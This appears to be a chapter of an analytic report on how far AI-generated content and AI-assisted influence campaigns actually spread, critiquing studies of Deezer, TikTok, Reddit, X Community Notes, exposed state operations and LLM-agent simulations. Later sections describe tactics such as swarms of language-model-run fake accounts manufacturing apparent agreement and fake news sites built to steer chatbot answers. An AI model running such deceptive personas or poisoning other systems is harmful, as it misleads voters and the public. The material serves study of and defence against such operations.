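In the field trials, researchers paid for an audience or chose where to post. Platform records show how far AI-generated content spreads without that help, but they are easy to misread. A fake video with ten million views proves that AI content can reach a large audience. To estimate how likely the next one is to do the same, a forecaster needs to know what share of all AI items posted spread widely, counting those that almost nobody watched.

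Most platforms don't publish how much of their content is AI-generated, since they would have to check everything users upload. The closest thing to a full count comes from music.

### AI music on Deezer

Since the start of 2025, the French streaming company Deezer has used software to detect fully AI-generated tracks. The table's figures for November 2025 come from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*, those for January 2026 from Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*, and those for October 2026 from a company press release, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

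| Date | AI tracks uploaded per day | Share of uploads | Share of all streams | AI streams that were fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | over 50,000 | 34% | about 0.5% | up to 70% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | about 39% | 1% to 3% | up to 85% (in 2025) |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1% to 3% | up to 85% (in 2025) |

AI tracks make up a large share of music uploads but a very small share of streams. The share of streams still overstates their audience, because fraudsters generate fake plays to collect royalties. If 85% of AI streams are fake, genuine plays of AI tracks are only 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. By comparison, 8% of streams across the whole catalogue were fraudulent.

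Many AI tracks seem to have no listeners. Deezer announced in July 2026 that it would delete AI tracks used for fraud and those that nobody had played for at least six months, according to PCWPlus' Hungarian news report *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*.

The gap between uploads and streams does not measure how much worse AI tracks do than comparable human ones, because uploads are all new, while streams include decades of established songs. Most new tracks by unknown musicians probably attract few listeners too. Deezer also excludes AI tracks from its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, one of the main ways people discover music. A fair comparison would follow AI and human tracks uploaded in the same week by artists with similar followings, on a service that treated both alike.

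AI music looks far more widespread when measured by the share of people who have it in their libraries than by its share of streams. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that Deezer checked the music libraries of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026 and found at least one fully AI-generated track in nearly 57% of them. This measure is closer to reach than a count of streams is, but it includes people with only one AI track. If one track in 1,000 were AI-generated and these tracks were scattered at random, a library of about 840 tracks would have a 57% chance of containing one. AI music can therefore reach most listeners even if nearly every individual AI track reaches very few people.

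### Search results on TikTok and Instagram

No comparable count of uploads exists for short video. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues at AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates platforms, studied search results instead in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025). In June 2025 they searched TikTok and Instagram from Spain, Germany and Poland for 13 hashtags that had no particular connection to AI, such as #history, #health and #trump. Two people independently examined the top 30 results for each search without seeing the captions or any AI labels.

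On TikTok, 183 of 720 results contained AI-generated imagery in the first round of searches and 161 of 690 did in a second round ten days later, about a quarter overall. On Instagram, 19 of 690 results did. These totals include videos that appeared in more than one search.

A quarter of the top results is a large share, but it does not show whether AI videos do better or worse than others. That depends on their share of all videos posted under those hashtags. A quarter of the top results would be very good if AI videos made up 10% of posts, but poor if they made up 40%. The sample includes only videos that ranked highly in a search, so it leaves out unsuccessful videos, both AI and non-AI.

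Within the sample, TikTok users sent AI videos to other people about 1.15 times as often as other videos, a statistically significant difference, but Stanusch and colleagues found no strong relationship between AI imagery and a video's position in the results. They classed four of the 30 most-viewed videos in the first round as "AI slop", their term for cheap, mass-produced AI content. If there were no other AI videos among the 30, AI made up 13% of the most-viewed videos, about half its share of all the results.

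### Accounts built around a format

Most of the AI videos on TikTok came from specialised accounts. Of 140 different AI videos, 121 came from accounts whose ten most recent posts all used AI imagery, and only nine came from accounts that mainly posted ordinary content. Stanusch and colleagues call the specialised accounts "agentic AI accounts" and believe that their owners automate much of the work. However, an account whose owner made each video by hand with AI tools would also meet the definition.

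Many of these accounts post small variations on a single kind of video, such as realistic footage of Donald Trump as a toddler. Others switch formats as trends change, from cartoon animals to public figures. A third type uses an AI voice to narrate shocking or mysterious stories over stock footage and generated images. One account of this type first posted crime stories, then switched entirely to repetitive weight-loss advertisements. Its owner may have used the stories to build an audience, or may have found that the advertisements made more money.

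An account's owner can adapt to a ranking algorithm without understanding it by trying several kinds of video, seeing which ones the platform shows widely, and making more of those. The forecast for the next video then rests on how similar videos from the same account did. On Twitter, too, an account's past success was the best predictor before posting. AI makes this method faster because the owner can produce a new variation in minutes.

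It is less clear how often the method works, because the sample contains only accounts that had a video near the top of a search and leaves out those whose formats never caught on. The high share of AI videos from specialised accounts could mean that specialisation helps, or just that such accounts post most of the AI videos on TikTok.

A successful format can also stop working when the platform changes its rules. In July 2025 YouTube updated its guidelines to better identify mass-produced and repetitive videos, and Deezer goes further by excluding AI tracks from its recommendations. Forecasting from a format's past reach means assuming that the platform will keep treating it the same way.

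### Image cascades on Reddit

Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil (2025) reported in *When GenAI Meets Fake News* that they could predict the spread of AI images almost perfectly. They collected 5,660 posts from five Reddit forums, including r/politics, r/conspiracy and r/deepfakes, and grouped them into 1,804 cascades. Posts were grouped together if they linked to the same image file, if one was a crosspost of another, or if the same author had posted similar images. The researchers then used one classifier to label images as AI-generated or not, and another to label posts as misinformation or not.

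| Label | Mean number of posts in a cascade | Mean score of a single post (Reddit votes) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.32 | 6,321 |
| Misinformation only | 2.58 | 35,567 |
| AI-generated only | 5.13 | 1,809 |
| Both | 26.96 | 22,991 |

Cascades that combine AI imagery and misinformation average 26.96 posts in the first column, but they are rare. The average across all 1,804 cascades is 3.14 posts, so no more than about 60 could have both labels, even if all the others were as small as those with neither label. A few very large cascades could therefore account for the high average.

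The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Suppose a cascade received a label if any of its posts did, and the classifier wrongly flagged one title in ten as misinformation. A cascade of two posts would then have a 19% chance of being mislabeled, and a cascade of 27 posts a 94% chance. Large cascades would be more likely to receive both labels simply because they contain more posts.

The AI labels are doubtful. The classifier was right for 91% of 109 test images, but the average Reddit post it labelled as AI-generated was 1,313 days old, which dates it to around the end of 2021, before the first popular image generators opened to the public. Some of the posts are much newer, but many of the older images were probably edited photographs or classification errors.

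Individual posts labelled only as AI-generated received less than a third as many votes as posts with neither label. However, the comparison does not control for forum, and a post in r/politics has a far larger potential audience than one in r/deepfakes.

Chauhan and colleagues scored their predictions of which cascades would go viral by area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen viral cascade a higher score than a randomly chosen non-viral one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Their models had an AUC of 0.957 using content, 0.995 using information about how the cascade spread, and 0.998 using both.

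These scores can't be compared directly with the low R² of forecasts made before posting, because the models used data from finished cascades. The content features were averages over all the posts in a cascade, including the later ones. The strongest predictors were the numbers of posts in the cascade that the classifiers had labelled as AI or misinformation. A cascade with 20 labelled posts must contain at least 20 posts, so this kind of feature partly reveals the outcome, a problem known as leakage.

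The outcome, "structural virality", is the average number of steps between two posts in a cascade, and it was also closely tied to size. If Reddit had no record of where a repost came from, the researchers linked it to the previous post in time, which turned nearly every cascade into a single chain. A chain of *n* posts has a structural virality of (*n* + 1)/3, so three posts give 1.3 and thirty give 10.3, regardless of what the images show. Chauhan and colleagues do not state what value a cascade needed to count as viral.

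Reposting was slow. In the fastest of the four groups, the first repost came after an average of 126 hours, and in the misinformation-only group after 2,370 hours, or more than three months. A forecaster watching the first few hours would usually have had no reposts to use, although the paper describes its information on spread as early signals.

Content did less well at predicting single posts, with an AUC of 0.83. Here the researchers defined viral posts as the top 20% on an index:

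*index = (votes + comments) ÷ (age of the post in hours + 1)*

The index was meant to capture an early burst of attention, but it divides a post's total votes and comments at the time of collection by its age in hours. A post with 10,000 votes and comments has an index of 10 if it is 1,000 hours old and 0.33 if it is 30,000 hours old, so the model was partly predicting the post's age. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 80% for labeling every post non-viral.

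Even without leakage, a model can have a high AUC and a low R². In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, ten reach 100,000 people and the rest reach 100. Suppose a model places all ten hits among its 50 highest scores but does not separate them from the other 40. Its AUC is 0.98, because 950 of the 990 other posts rank below every hit. But its best forecast for each of the 50 is a one-in-five chance of a hit, so its R² is only about 0.19.

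### Virality share on X

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of AI-generated images and videos with other misleading ones. It uses data from Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter) in which volunteers write corrections to posts and rate one another's notes. The researchers took the 1.8 million notes from January 2021 to January 2026 that described a post as misleading, used keywords to select those about images or videos, and retrieved the posts that were still online. This gave 66,135 note-post pairs with images and 86,131 with videos.

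They sorted the posts into AI-generated media, edited media and "miscaptioned" media (genuine pictures with a false description). They classified each post once by keywords in the note and once with an AI model, with a further round when the two disagreed. In a manual check, the AI label was right for 91% of images and 87% of videos. AI-generated media made up 16.3% of the image data and 12.8% of the video data.

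A post counted as viral if its likes, reposts and replies together put it in the top 1% of image or video posts for that month. The researchers then calculated each category's virality share:

*virality share = category's share of viral posts ÷ category's share of all posts in the data*

A value of 1 means that the category appears among viral posts exactly as often as its overall frequency would suggest.

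| Category | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| Edited | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| Miscaptioned | 0.91 | 0.97 |

In a month with 10,000 image posts, of which 1,630 are AI-generated, 100 posts would be viral by definition. If AI images went viral in proportion to their number, they would make up about 16 of those 100. A virality share of 1.56 raises that to about 25. An AI image would then be about 1.75 times as likely as another image to go viral, but its chance would still be only about 1.6%, compared with 0.9% for other images. The same calculation for video gives a chance of 1.25% for AI-generated posts and 0.96% for others.

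The data contain at most about 2,000 image posts a month, so at most about 20 count as viral. If AI images went viral in proportion to their share of posts, three of those 20 would be AI images, and one more would raise that month's virality share by about 0.3. The excess is unlikely to come from a few lucky posts, because it appeared in most months for both images and videos. But Chrysidis and colleagues did not adjust for who posted the images or what they were about.

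The score used here to define "viral" gives a like the same weight as a repost. A like shows that someone saw and approved of a post but, unlike a repost, it does not directly pass the post on. AI posts tended to attract more likes relative to reposts and replies than miscaptioned posts did.

### Posts that enter the data because people saw them

A misleading post gets a Community Note only if a volunteer sees it and decides to write one, so data based on these notes mostly leaves out posts that nobody noticed. This shows in an earlier Community Notes study, *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025), which covers 82,076 posts whose notes other users had rated as helpful. The posts averaged about 2 million impressions and 1,400 reposts each, with totals of more than 168 billion impressions and 115 million reposts. By comparison, fewer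 than 3% of cascades in the 2015 Twitter data reached even ten retweets.

Neither dataset can show what fraction of all AI posts travel. A comparison between AI and other posts might still be fair if volunteers missed the same proportion of each, but small differences in flagging can create a large difference in apparent virality. Suppose that AI and miscaptioned posts are in truth equally likely to spread, and that volunteers flag half the widely seen posts of either kind. Among posts with a small audience, they flag 2% of the AI ones, which may look like harmless jokes, and 4% of the miscaptioned ones:

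| | AI posts | Miscaptioned posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posted | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Widely seen | 100 | 100 |
| Widely seen and flagged | 50 | 50 |
| Little seen and flagged | 198 | 396 |
| Widely seen posts as a share of flagged posts | 20% | 11% |

In the flagged data, AI posts appear 1.8 times as likely to spread as other posts, although the true chance is 1% for both. Spreading also appears 11 to 20 times as common as it really is.

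The bias could run in the other direction. If visible errors make AI images easy to recognise, volunteers might flag more of the little-seen ones, making AI posts look less viral than they are. Chrysidis and colleagues found some evidence for each possibility. The first note took an average of 11.7 hours to appear on AI images and 9.4 hours on miscaptioned images, so volunteers may overlook AI posts more easily at first. But among videos with notes, users agreed on a verdict for 36% of AI videos and about 30% of others, so a dataset limited to notes that users rated as helpful, like the earlier study's, might be more likely to include AI posts. The net effect is unknown and could be as large as the differences in virality that the researchers found.

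### Account, topic and format held fixed

Drolsbach and colleagues tried to separate AI origin from the other ways AI posts differ. Their data run from January 2023 to January 2025 and include 6,024 AI posts, or 7.3% of the total. Only 13% of the AI posts had no picture or video, compared with 30% of the other misleading posts. The AI posts were also about twice as likely to be about entertainment, and they came from smaller accounts, with 596,000 followers on average compared with 882,000 for the others.

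The researchers used a regression to compare posts with similar characteristics. It adjusted for each account's follower count, number of accounts followed, age and verification status, and for each post's topic, tone, media type and month. It also adjusted for an AI model's ratings of how believable and harmful each post was.

| Measure | Difference before adjustment | Difference after adjustment |
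|---|---|---|
| Impressions | +40% | +12% |
| Likes | +48% | +19% |
| Reposts | +17% | +16% |

Of these measures, impressions are the closest to reach, although they count a person again each time the post appears. More than two thirds of the AI advantage in impressions disappeared once the researchers compared similar posts. The advantage in reposts hardly changed, but it was much smaller than the effect of format. Posts with a video had 46% more reposts than posts with no media, and posts with an image had 30% more.

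The remaining 12% could still come from differences that the regression did not control for, such as the account's past success. Two accounts with the same number of followers can differ greatly in how active those followers are, and owners who use AI may work harder at finding successful formats. The "type of media" variable separates videos from images but ignores their content, so a video of a president as a toddler and a staged news interview count as the same type.

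Adjusting for believability could instead hide part of a real effect. The AI model classified 77% of AI posts as hard to believe, compared with 62% of the others, and hard-to-believe posts had more likes and impressions. If AI increases reach partly by letting people make absurd scenes that others enjoy, the regression removes that part of the effect. A forecaster who can see the post would want to make the adjustment, but a researcher studying how AI affects the spread of misinformation might not.

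The results apply to a narrow class of content. The comparison is with other misleading posts, not ordinary ones, and most of the AI posts contained images or videos. A volunteer can often spot a fake photograph but is unlikely to recognise that a language model wrote a persuasive paragraph. AI-written text, which most persuasion trials study, is therefore largely missing from these records or counted as human-written.

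A stronger test would compare AI and human posts from the same account, on the same topic and in the same format, using everything the account posted rather than only what volunteers flagged. Drolsbach and colleagues' data could supply few such pairs, since accounts that shared AI posts appeared with an average of only 1.44 posts each.

Even if the 12% difference is entirely due to AI, knowing that AI made a post would barely improve a forecast of its impressions already based on the account, topic and type of media. If similar posts typically differ from the average by a factor of four in impressions, AI origin would account for about 0.05% of the variance in log impressions when 7% of posts are AI-generated, and about 0.2% if half of them were.

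## Influence campaigns and posting in volume

Knowing that AI made a post barely improves a forecast of its reach, but someone running an influence campaign may not need to forecast single posts. AI can produce thousands of posts cheaply, and the campaign can succeed if any few of them spread widely. In the Twitter studies, averages over many posts were also much easier to forecast than single posts.

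### The chance of at least one success

Say that each post has a probability *p* of passing some threshold, such as 100,000 views. If the posts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* posts passes it is

*P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each post has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 1,000 posts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and 5,000 posts have a 99% chance. An operator who publishes 5,000 posts can therefore be nearly sure that at least one will succeed, without being able to predict which.

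Posts in real campaigns are rarely independent, so the table compares independent posts with two other cases. In the "shared removal" case, the platform has a 50% chance of removing the whole network before anything spreads. In the "shared quality" case, one campaign in ten has accounts good enough to give each post a 1 in 100 chance and the other nine have no chance, so the average chance per post is still 1 in 1,000.

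| Number of posts | Independent | Shared removal | Shared quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 5% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 32% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 50% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 10% |

If the platform removed a random half of the posts, instead of having a 50% chance of removing the whole network, 5,000 posts would still have a 92% chance of at least one success. Posting more makes up for the failure of individual posts, but not for a risk that all the posts share.

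### Why totals settle slowly

One success doesn't make the total audience predictable. Suppose reach follows roughly the same pattern as the Facebook cascades in Cheng and colleagues' study: every post reaches at least one person, a fraction 1/*x* of posts reach more than *x* people, and no post reaches more than a million. The average reach is then about 15 people and the standard deviation about 1,400, or 95 times the average. For a campaign of *n* independent posts,

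*standard deviation of the total ÷ expected total = 95 ÷ √n*

With 1,000 posts, the standard deviation of their total reach is three times the expected total, and with 10,000 it is about equal to the expected total. Reducing it to 10% of the expected total takes about 900,000 posts. If the standard deviation of a single post's reach were equal to the average reach, 100 posts would be enough.

A campaign's total reach becomes predictable only slowly as it adds posts, because so much of the total comes from rare posts. In this example, posts that reach more than 10,000 people supply 38% of the expected total, but a campaign of 1,000 posts has less than a 10% chance of containing one. Most campaigns of that size therefore fall short of the expected total, and a few greatly exceed it.

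As a campaign posts more, each post also tends to reach fewer new people. In a community of 100,000 people where each post reaches a random 1%, 100 posts reach about 63,000 distinct people, and another 400 posts add only about 36,000. Real audiences overlap more, because the same followers see most of an account's posts.

### One prompt, six accounts

The reach of posts in exposed influence campaigns can vary widely. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, who generated seven tweets with a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. Their view counts ranged from 57 to over 150,000.

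The first tweet came from an account with over 600,000 followers and the second from one with 827. The first got about 2,600 times as many views, but less than four times as many per follower. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI. Two tweets from opposite ends of the range can't show how closely views track followers in general, but this result is consistent with the forecasts from Twitter data, in which the account mattered far more than the content.

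View counts for another Russian campaign's videos varied almost as much. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), the most-viewed video had 63,300 views and the least-viewed had 87. Fifty of the campaign's YouTube videos had 255,000 views in total, and investigators saw no sign of wider resonance.

The closest available figure to a success rate for a large campaign comes from an operator's own records. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to edit status reports on covert operations, and one report listed more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of the posts had more than 300 shares or comments, a success rate of at most 0.3%. If each post succeeded independently at that rate, 1,000 posts would have up to a 95% chance of at least one success.

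A campaign by the same organisation against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, did much worse than this rate might suggest. Its YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the most-viewed image that investigators found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, a kind of shared failure that the simple formula leaves out.

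OpenAI could not verify the user's figures, and some of the shares and comments may have come from the operation's own accounts. The content investigators found did not appear to come from ChatGPT, although the user described using locally run Chinese AI models. The 0.3% is therefore a rough figure for a large operation that used some AI, rather than a success rate for AI-written posts.

### The Breakout Scale

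Investigators seldom know how many people a campaign reached, so many rate how far its content spread instead. Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* proposes six categories based on evidence that outsiders can observe. The table shows where OpenAI has placed some of the campaigns that used its models.

| Category | How far the content spread | Campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | "Tech and Tariffs" (June 2026) |
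| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | Network around "Focus Lens News" (low end) |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | International Burke Institute (August 2026, low end); "Fish Food", the Rybar case (February 2026, top end) |
| 4 | Mainstream media | "Trolling Stone" and "No Bell" (February 2026, both low end); "Bogus Bylines" (October 2026) |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people | "Dark Clark" (October 2026) |
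| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | – |

A higher category does not always mean a larger audience. "No Bell", a Russian campaign whose largest known Facebook page had about 3,000 followers, was rated 4 because African news sites published its articles. "Fish Food" was rated 3, although Rybar's main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers. No one can convert these ratings into a number of people reached, and multiplying a rating by the persuasive effect from a trial would be meaningless.

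The campaigns with the lowest ratings did reach very few people. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that most posts from "Tech and Tariffs", a Chinese campaign against American trade and technology policy, had little or no observable engagement. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), posts from the International Burke Institute, a fake think tank promoted from Russia, typically had few views, but its operators' Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Follower counts can also be misleading. The main X account in the "Focus Lens News" case had 17,000 followers, but OpenAI noted that its history was typical of a hijacked account.

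OpenAI has rated some influence campaigns higher than those in its early reports. None of the five campaigns it exposed in May 2024 scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). In October 2026, OpenAI rated an Iranian campaign 4 and a Russian campaign 5, the first to receive that rating, as Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*. The Iranian campaign, "Bogus Bylines", had placed almost 100 articles under false names. The Russian one, "Dark Clark", ran a supposed research centre in Latin America.

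AI-written content does not seem to explain the highest rating. According to *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the "Dark Clark" operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, and in most cases investigators did not see them using it to create campaign content. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) adds that much of the centre's published material was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they worked for Russians.

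Several of the higher-rated campaigns got their articles into existing news outlets. An outlet already has readers, so the reach of an article it accepts should be easier to forecast than that of a post from a new account. It is uncertain, though, whether an editor will accept the article. The pro-Russian campaign Operation Overload seeks media attention more openly, by emailing hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checkers to ask them to investigate its fakes, according to RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. Even an article that debunks a fake can show it to people who would not otherwise have seen it.

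Some campaigns don't need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale works for campaigns that try to go viral but misses those that build relationships or slowly become part of a community. A campaign that wins the trust of fifty officials, for example, could matter a great deal and still rate a 1 on the scale. The paper cites a 2025 case in which a commercial service used Anthropic's Claude to run fake personas for its clients.

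### A propaganda site that adopted AI

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied what happened when the propaganda site DCWeekly started using AI. The site was part of a Russian-backed network that journalists and researchers exposed in December 2023. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, the study covered nearly 23,000 articles from before and after the change, and output roughly doubled. The researchers also tested articles from both periods on readers. Dolan (2025), in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, reports that the later articles were no less credible or persuasive.

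These results cover the number of messages and their effect on each reader, but not how many people read the messages. If each article has the same independent 1 in 1,000 chance of spreading widely, going from 1,000 articles to 2,000 raises the chance of at least one success from 63% to 86%. If the site mostly has regular readers with limited time, they may only divide that time among more articles. The comparison also covers a single site over time, so new staff or funding could explain part of the increase in output.

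ISPR's *AI propaganda is dangerously persuasive* (2024) reports that Josh Goldstein, who led an earlier experiment on AI-written propaganda, warned against assuming that a campaign is effective just because it uses AI. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but considers their influence on public opinion an open question.

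### The 2026 US midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million in the November 2026 midterms, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project considers its count almost certainly too low. The average is over $620,000 per ad, enough to buy a large and fairly predictable audience, but the same money would have shown a human-made ad to a similar number of people.

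Foreign campaigns also targeted the US midterms. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) cites people familiar with US intelligence who described Russia as the most aggressive of the three countries. Officials feared that foreign operators would use chatbots to plan campaigns, but in mid-October it was unclear whether they were doing so. AI-generated content was already in use, according to a New York Times report relayed in NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026). In late October, researchers told NPR that Kremlin-backed groups were again using tactics from earlier elections (Bond, 2026, *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms*).

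Some campaigns reached, or tried to reach, voters through chatbots. On October 20, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) describes a network of fake local news sites across 14 states meant to influence chatbots' answers about candidates.

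Spending and the number of fake sites measure a campaign's activity rather than its reach. For a false claim in chatbot answers, reach is roughly

*people who ask about the subject × share of answers that repeat the claim*

Researchers can estimate the second term by asking a chatbot the same question many times. The companies know the first term but rarely publish it. The potential audience is large. Xinhua reports that about 40% of voters in one survey had received election information from an AI search summary. But far fewer people would have asked about Talarico in the two weeks before the vote.

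### Campaigns that investigators miss

Exposed campaigns may be less successful than the ones nobody finds. A careless operator is easier to catch, and a platform that removes a network in its first week also stops it from gaining an audience. AI developers can intervene even earlier. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to WDBO, an Orlando radio station, Anthropic may see influence operations on Claude while their operators are still building them. The low reach of such a campaign reflects how early the company found it, so it can't be used to judge how well the campaign would have done.

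The effect on apparent success rates could be large. If ten of 100 campaigns reach a wide audience, and investigators catch 45 of the 90 that fail but only one of the ten that succeed, they will find 46 campaigns. They would then conclude that about 2% succeed, when the true figure is 10%.

Campaigns that reach many people can also be easier to find, because journalists investigate widely seen claims. Community Notes data have this bias, which is one reason to be cautious about the higher share of AI images that went viral on X. Reports from AI developers probably overrepresent campaigns that reach few people, since developers can detect misuse before the content spreads. These reports also miss operators who run open models on their own computers, as the Chinese user claimed to do.

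Detecting influence campaigns depends on institutions as well as technology. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, reports that cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners weakened before the midterms. As a result, fewer campaigns might be detected even if just as many are run.

### Manufactured popularity

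So far, each post's success has depended on how real people and algorithms respond to it, but a campaign could also try to fake the early response. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha et al., 2026) argues that this is becoming much easier. Language models can now control many accounts that coordinate with little human help, adapt to the people around them and write in different voices. Such a "swarm" could enter many communities and promote the same ideas in each, making those ideas look popular.

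When a thousand people reach the same view independently, others can reasonably treat their agreement as evidence. Agreement among a thousand accounts run by one operator should count as a single opinion, but readers can't see that the accounts are connected. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* calls this illusion of agreement the main danger, because it can change opinions and norms.

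A swarm can create this illusion even if each post reaches few people. In the community of 100,000 people described earlier, if 500 posts each reached a random 1% of members, the average member would see five of them. This overlap helps make a view look common, although it reduces the number of different people the posts reach.

Existing experiments support part of the argument. When researchers inverted the download counts in an online music market, false popularity became real for most songs. In another experiment, a single unearned upvote on a comment made later users more likely to upvote it. Operators already try to exploit this effect. WDBO reports that Anthropic found groups that created hundreds of accounts, which posed as ordinary people and promoted the same political view for a week. But Schroeder and colleagues' article is a policy argument and does not measure how much a swarm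 would increase a post's reach.

AI makes text cheap to produce but does not supply followers, so posting more may not add much reach. Suppose 0.1% of followers reshare a post and the average real resharer has 500 followers, so that each reshare leads directly to 0.5 more on average. Fifty reshares by real users then lead to about 50 more in total, while fifty by fake accounts with five real followers each lead to about half a reshare. Fake accounts like these can add much reach only if the ranking algorithm or other users treat their activity as real popularity.

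Existing operations also needed many people. The Chinese user's reports referred to 300 operators in one province and thousands of accounts, and most of the posts investigators found still had no genuine engagement. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI agents to take over much of this work. That would make a campaign cheaper to run, but platforms could still remove its accounts.

Swarms may be harder to detect than older networks because their accounts need not repeat the same text. But many accounts have to support a post within a short time to make it look popular early, and that pattern can reveal them. The Max Planck Society says that defences should detect statistically unlikely agreement. However, major news can produce the same pattern, just as it can produce spikes in a Hawkes model's background rate.

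Audiences may also ignore manufactured support. The operators of "Trolling Stone", who defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, posted most of their comments under their own articles, and their Facebook posts typically had single-digit engagement. People directed these accounts, so their failure is only weak evidence of how AI agents that could learn from each response would perform. Van de Rijt's experiments suggest that people often correct a false lead in popularity, but only if they have a preference of their own and can find the alternative.

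If swarms do work, they will make reach harder for outsiders to forecast. The most accurate forecasts rely on engagement in a post's first minutes or hours, which a swarm would fake. A forecaster who counted the fake reshares as real would overestimate the audience, though the operator would know which ones were fake. A platform that later identified the fake accounts could measure their effect by comparing real engagement on the posts they boosted with real engagement on similar posts they didn't boost.

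## Simulated audiences as forecasters

Field trials require money, a platform and real users. Some researchers want to replace these trials with simulations in which each language-model agent plays one user, reads a simulated feed and decides what to reshare. A developer could test the same post hundreds of times before releasing a model, without exposing anyone to propaganda. But the results would be of little use unless the agents respond to posts, and to each other's choices, roughly as people do.

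### How a simulation works

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MIDSim*, simulated the spread of one news event on Twitter and on two Chinese platforms, Sina Weibo and RedNote. They modelled each agent on a real user, with that user's biography, follow links and level of activity, and a summary of interests that a language model wrote from the user's past posts. Each agent also keeps a memory of what it has recently seen and done. The simulation then repeats four steps:

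1. The software draws at random which agents are online. Active users have a higher chance.
2. Each online agent sees recent posts from accounts it follows, replies and mentions addressed to it, and up to five recommended posts that match its interests. It can also search for more.
3. The agent decides whether to ignore, reshare or comment on what it has seen, and writes any text itself.
4. Its reshares and comments join the posts that other agents can see in the next round.

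Because of the random draws, two runs with the same agents and starting posts can end differently. The spread of results over many runs is the forecast's range.

Liu and colleagues ran each setting only three times, while Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, ran a simpler simulation 100 times per setting. Their 1,000 agents had no individual identities. Each saw a political post and the number of accounts it followed that supported the post, then chose whether to share it. The researchers made a few random agents share the post first, then asked the others again whenever more of their contacts had shared it, until no new agents did. On a sparse network, a post about the right to own a gun jumped from 1.6% of agents to about 73%, while three other posts grew gradually as the researchers added more initial sharers.

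Baumann and Starnini could also forecast these cascades without running them, by measuring how a single agent responds. They had to include how many accounts the agent followed. When 2 of its 10 contacts had shared a post, an agent shared it at most 1% of the time, but when 20 of 100 had, it did so 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. These results show that a population of agents can be predictable, but the researchers did not compare it with a human population.

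### Simulated and actual spread

Liu and colleagues did make that comparison, using a leak of reviewer information at a machine-learning conference in November 2025. With the better of two language models on each platform, the simulated total of reposts, comments and replies was off by 2% to 5%. On RedNote, several older models in which posts spread only along follow links were off by more than 80%.

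The test was much easier than a real forecast, however, because the researchers filled the simulation with users who had taken part in the event. The Weibo data contain 130 users and 114 reposts, so a forecaster who assumed one repost per user would have been off by only 14%, and by 17% on RedNote. A real forecaster has to start with everyone who might see a post, most of whom will do nothing. Liu and colleagues also set the chance that a user sees a followed account's post to 100% on the Chinese platforms and 5.5% on Twitter. If they chose the lower figure to fit the Twitter data, some of the accuracy there comes from the fitting.

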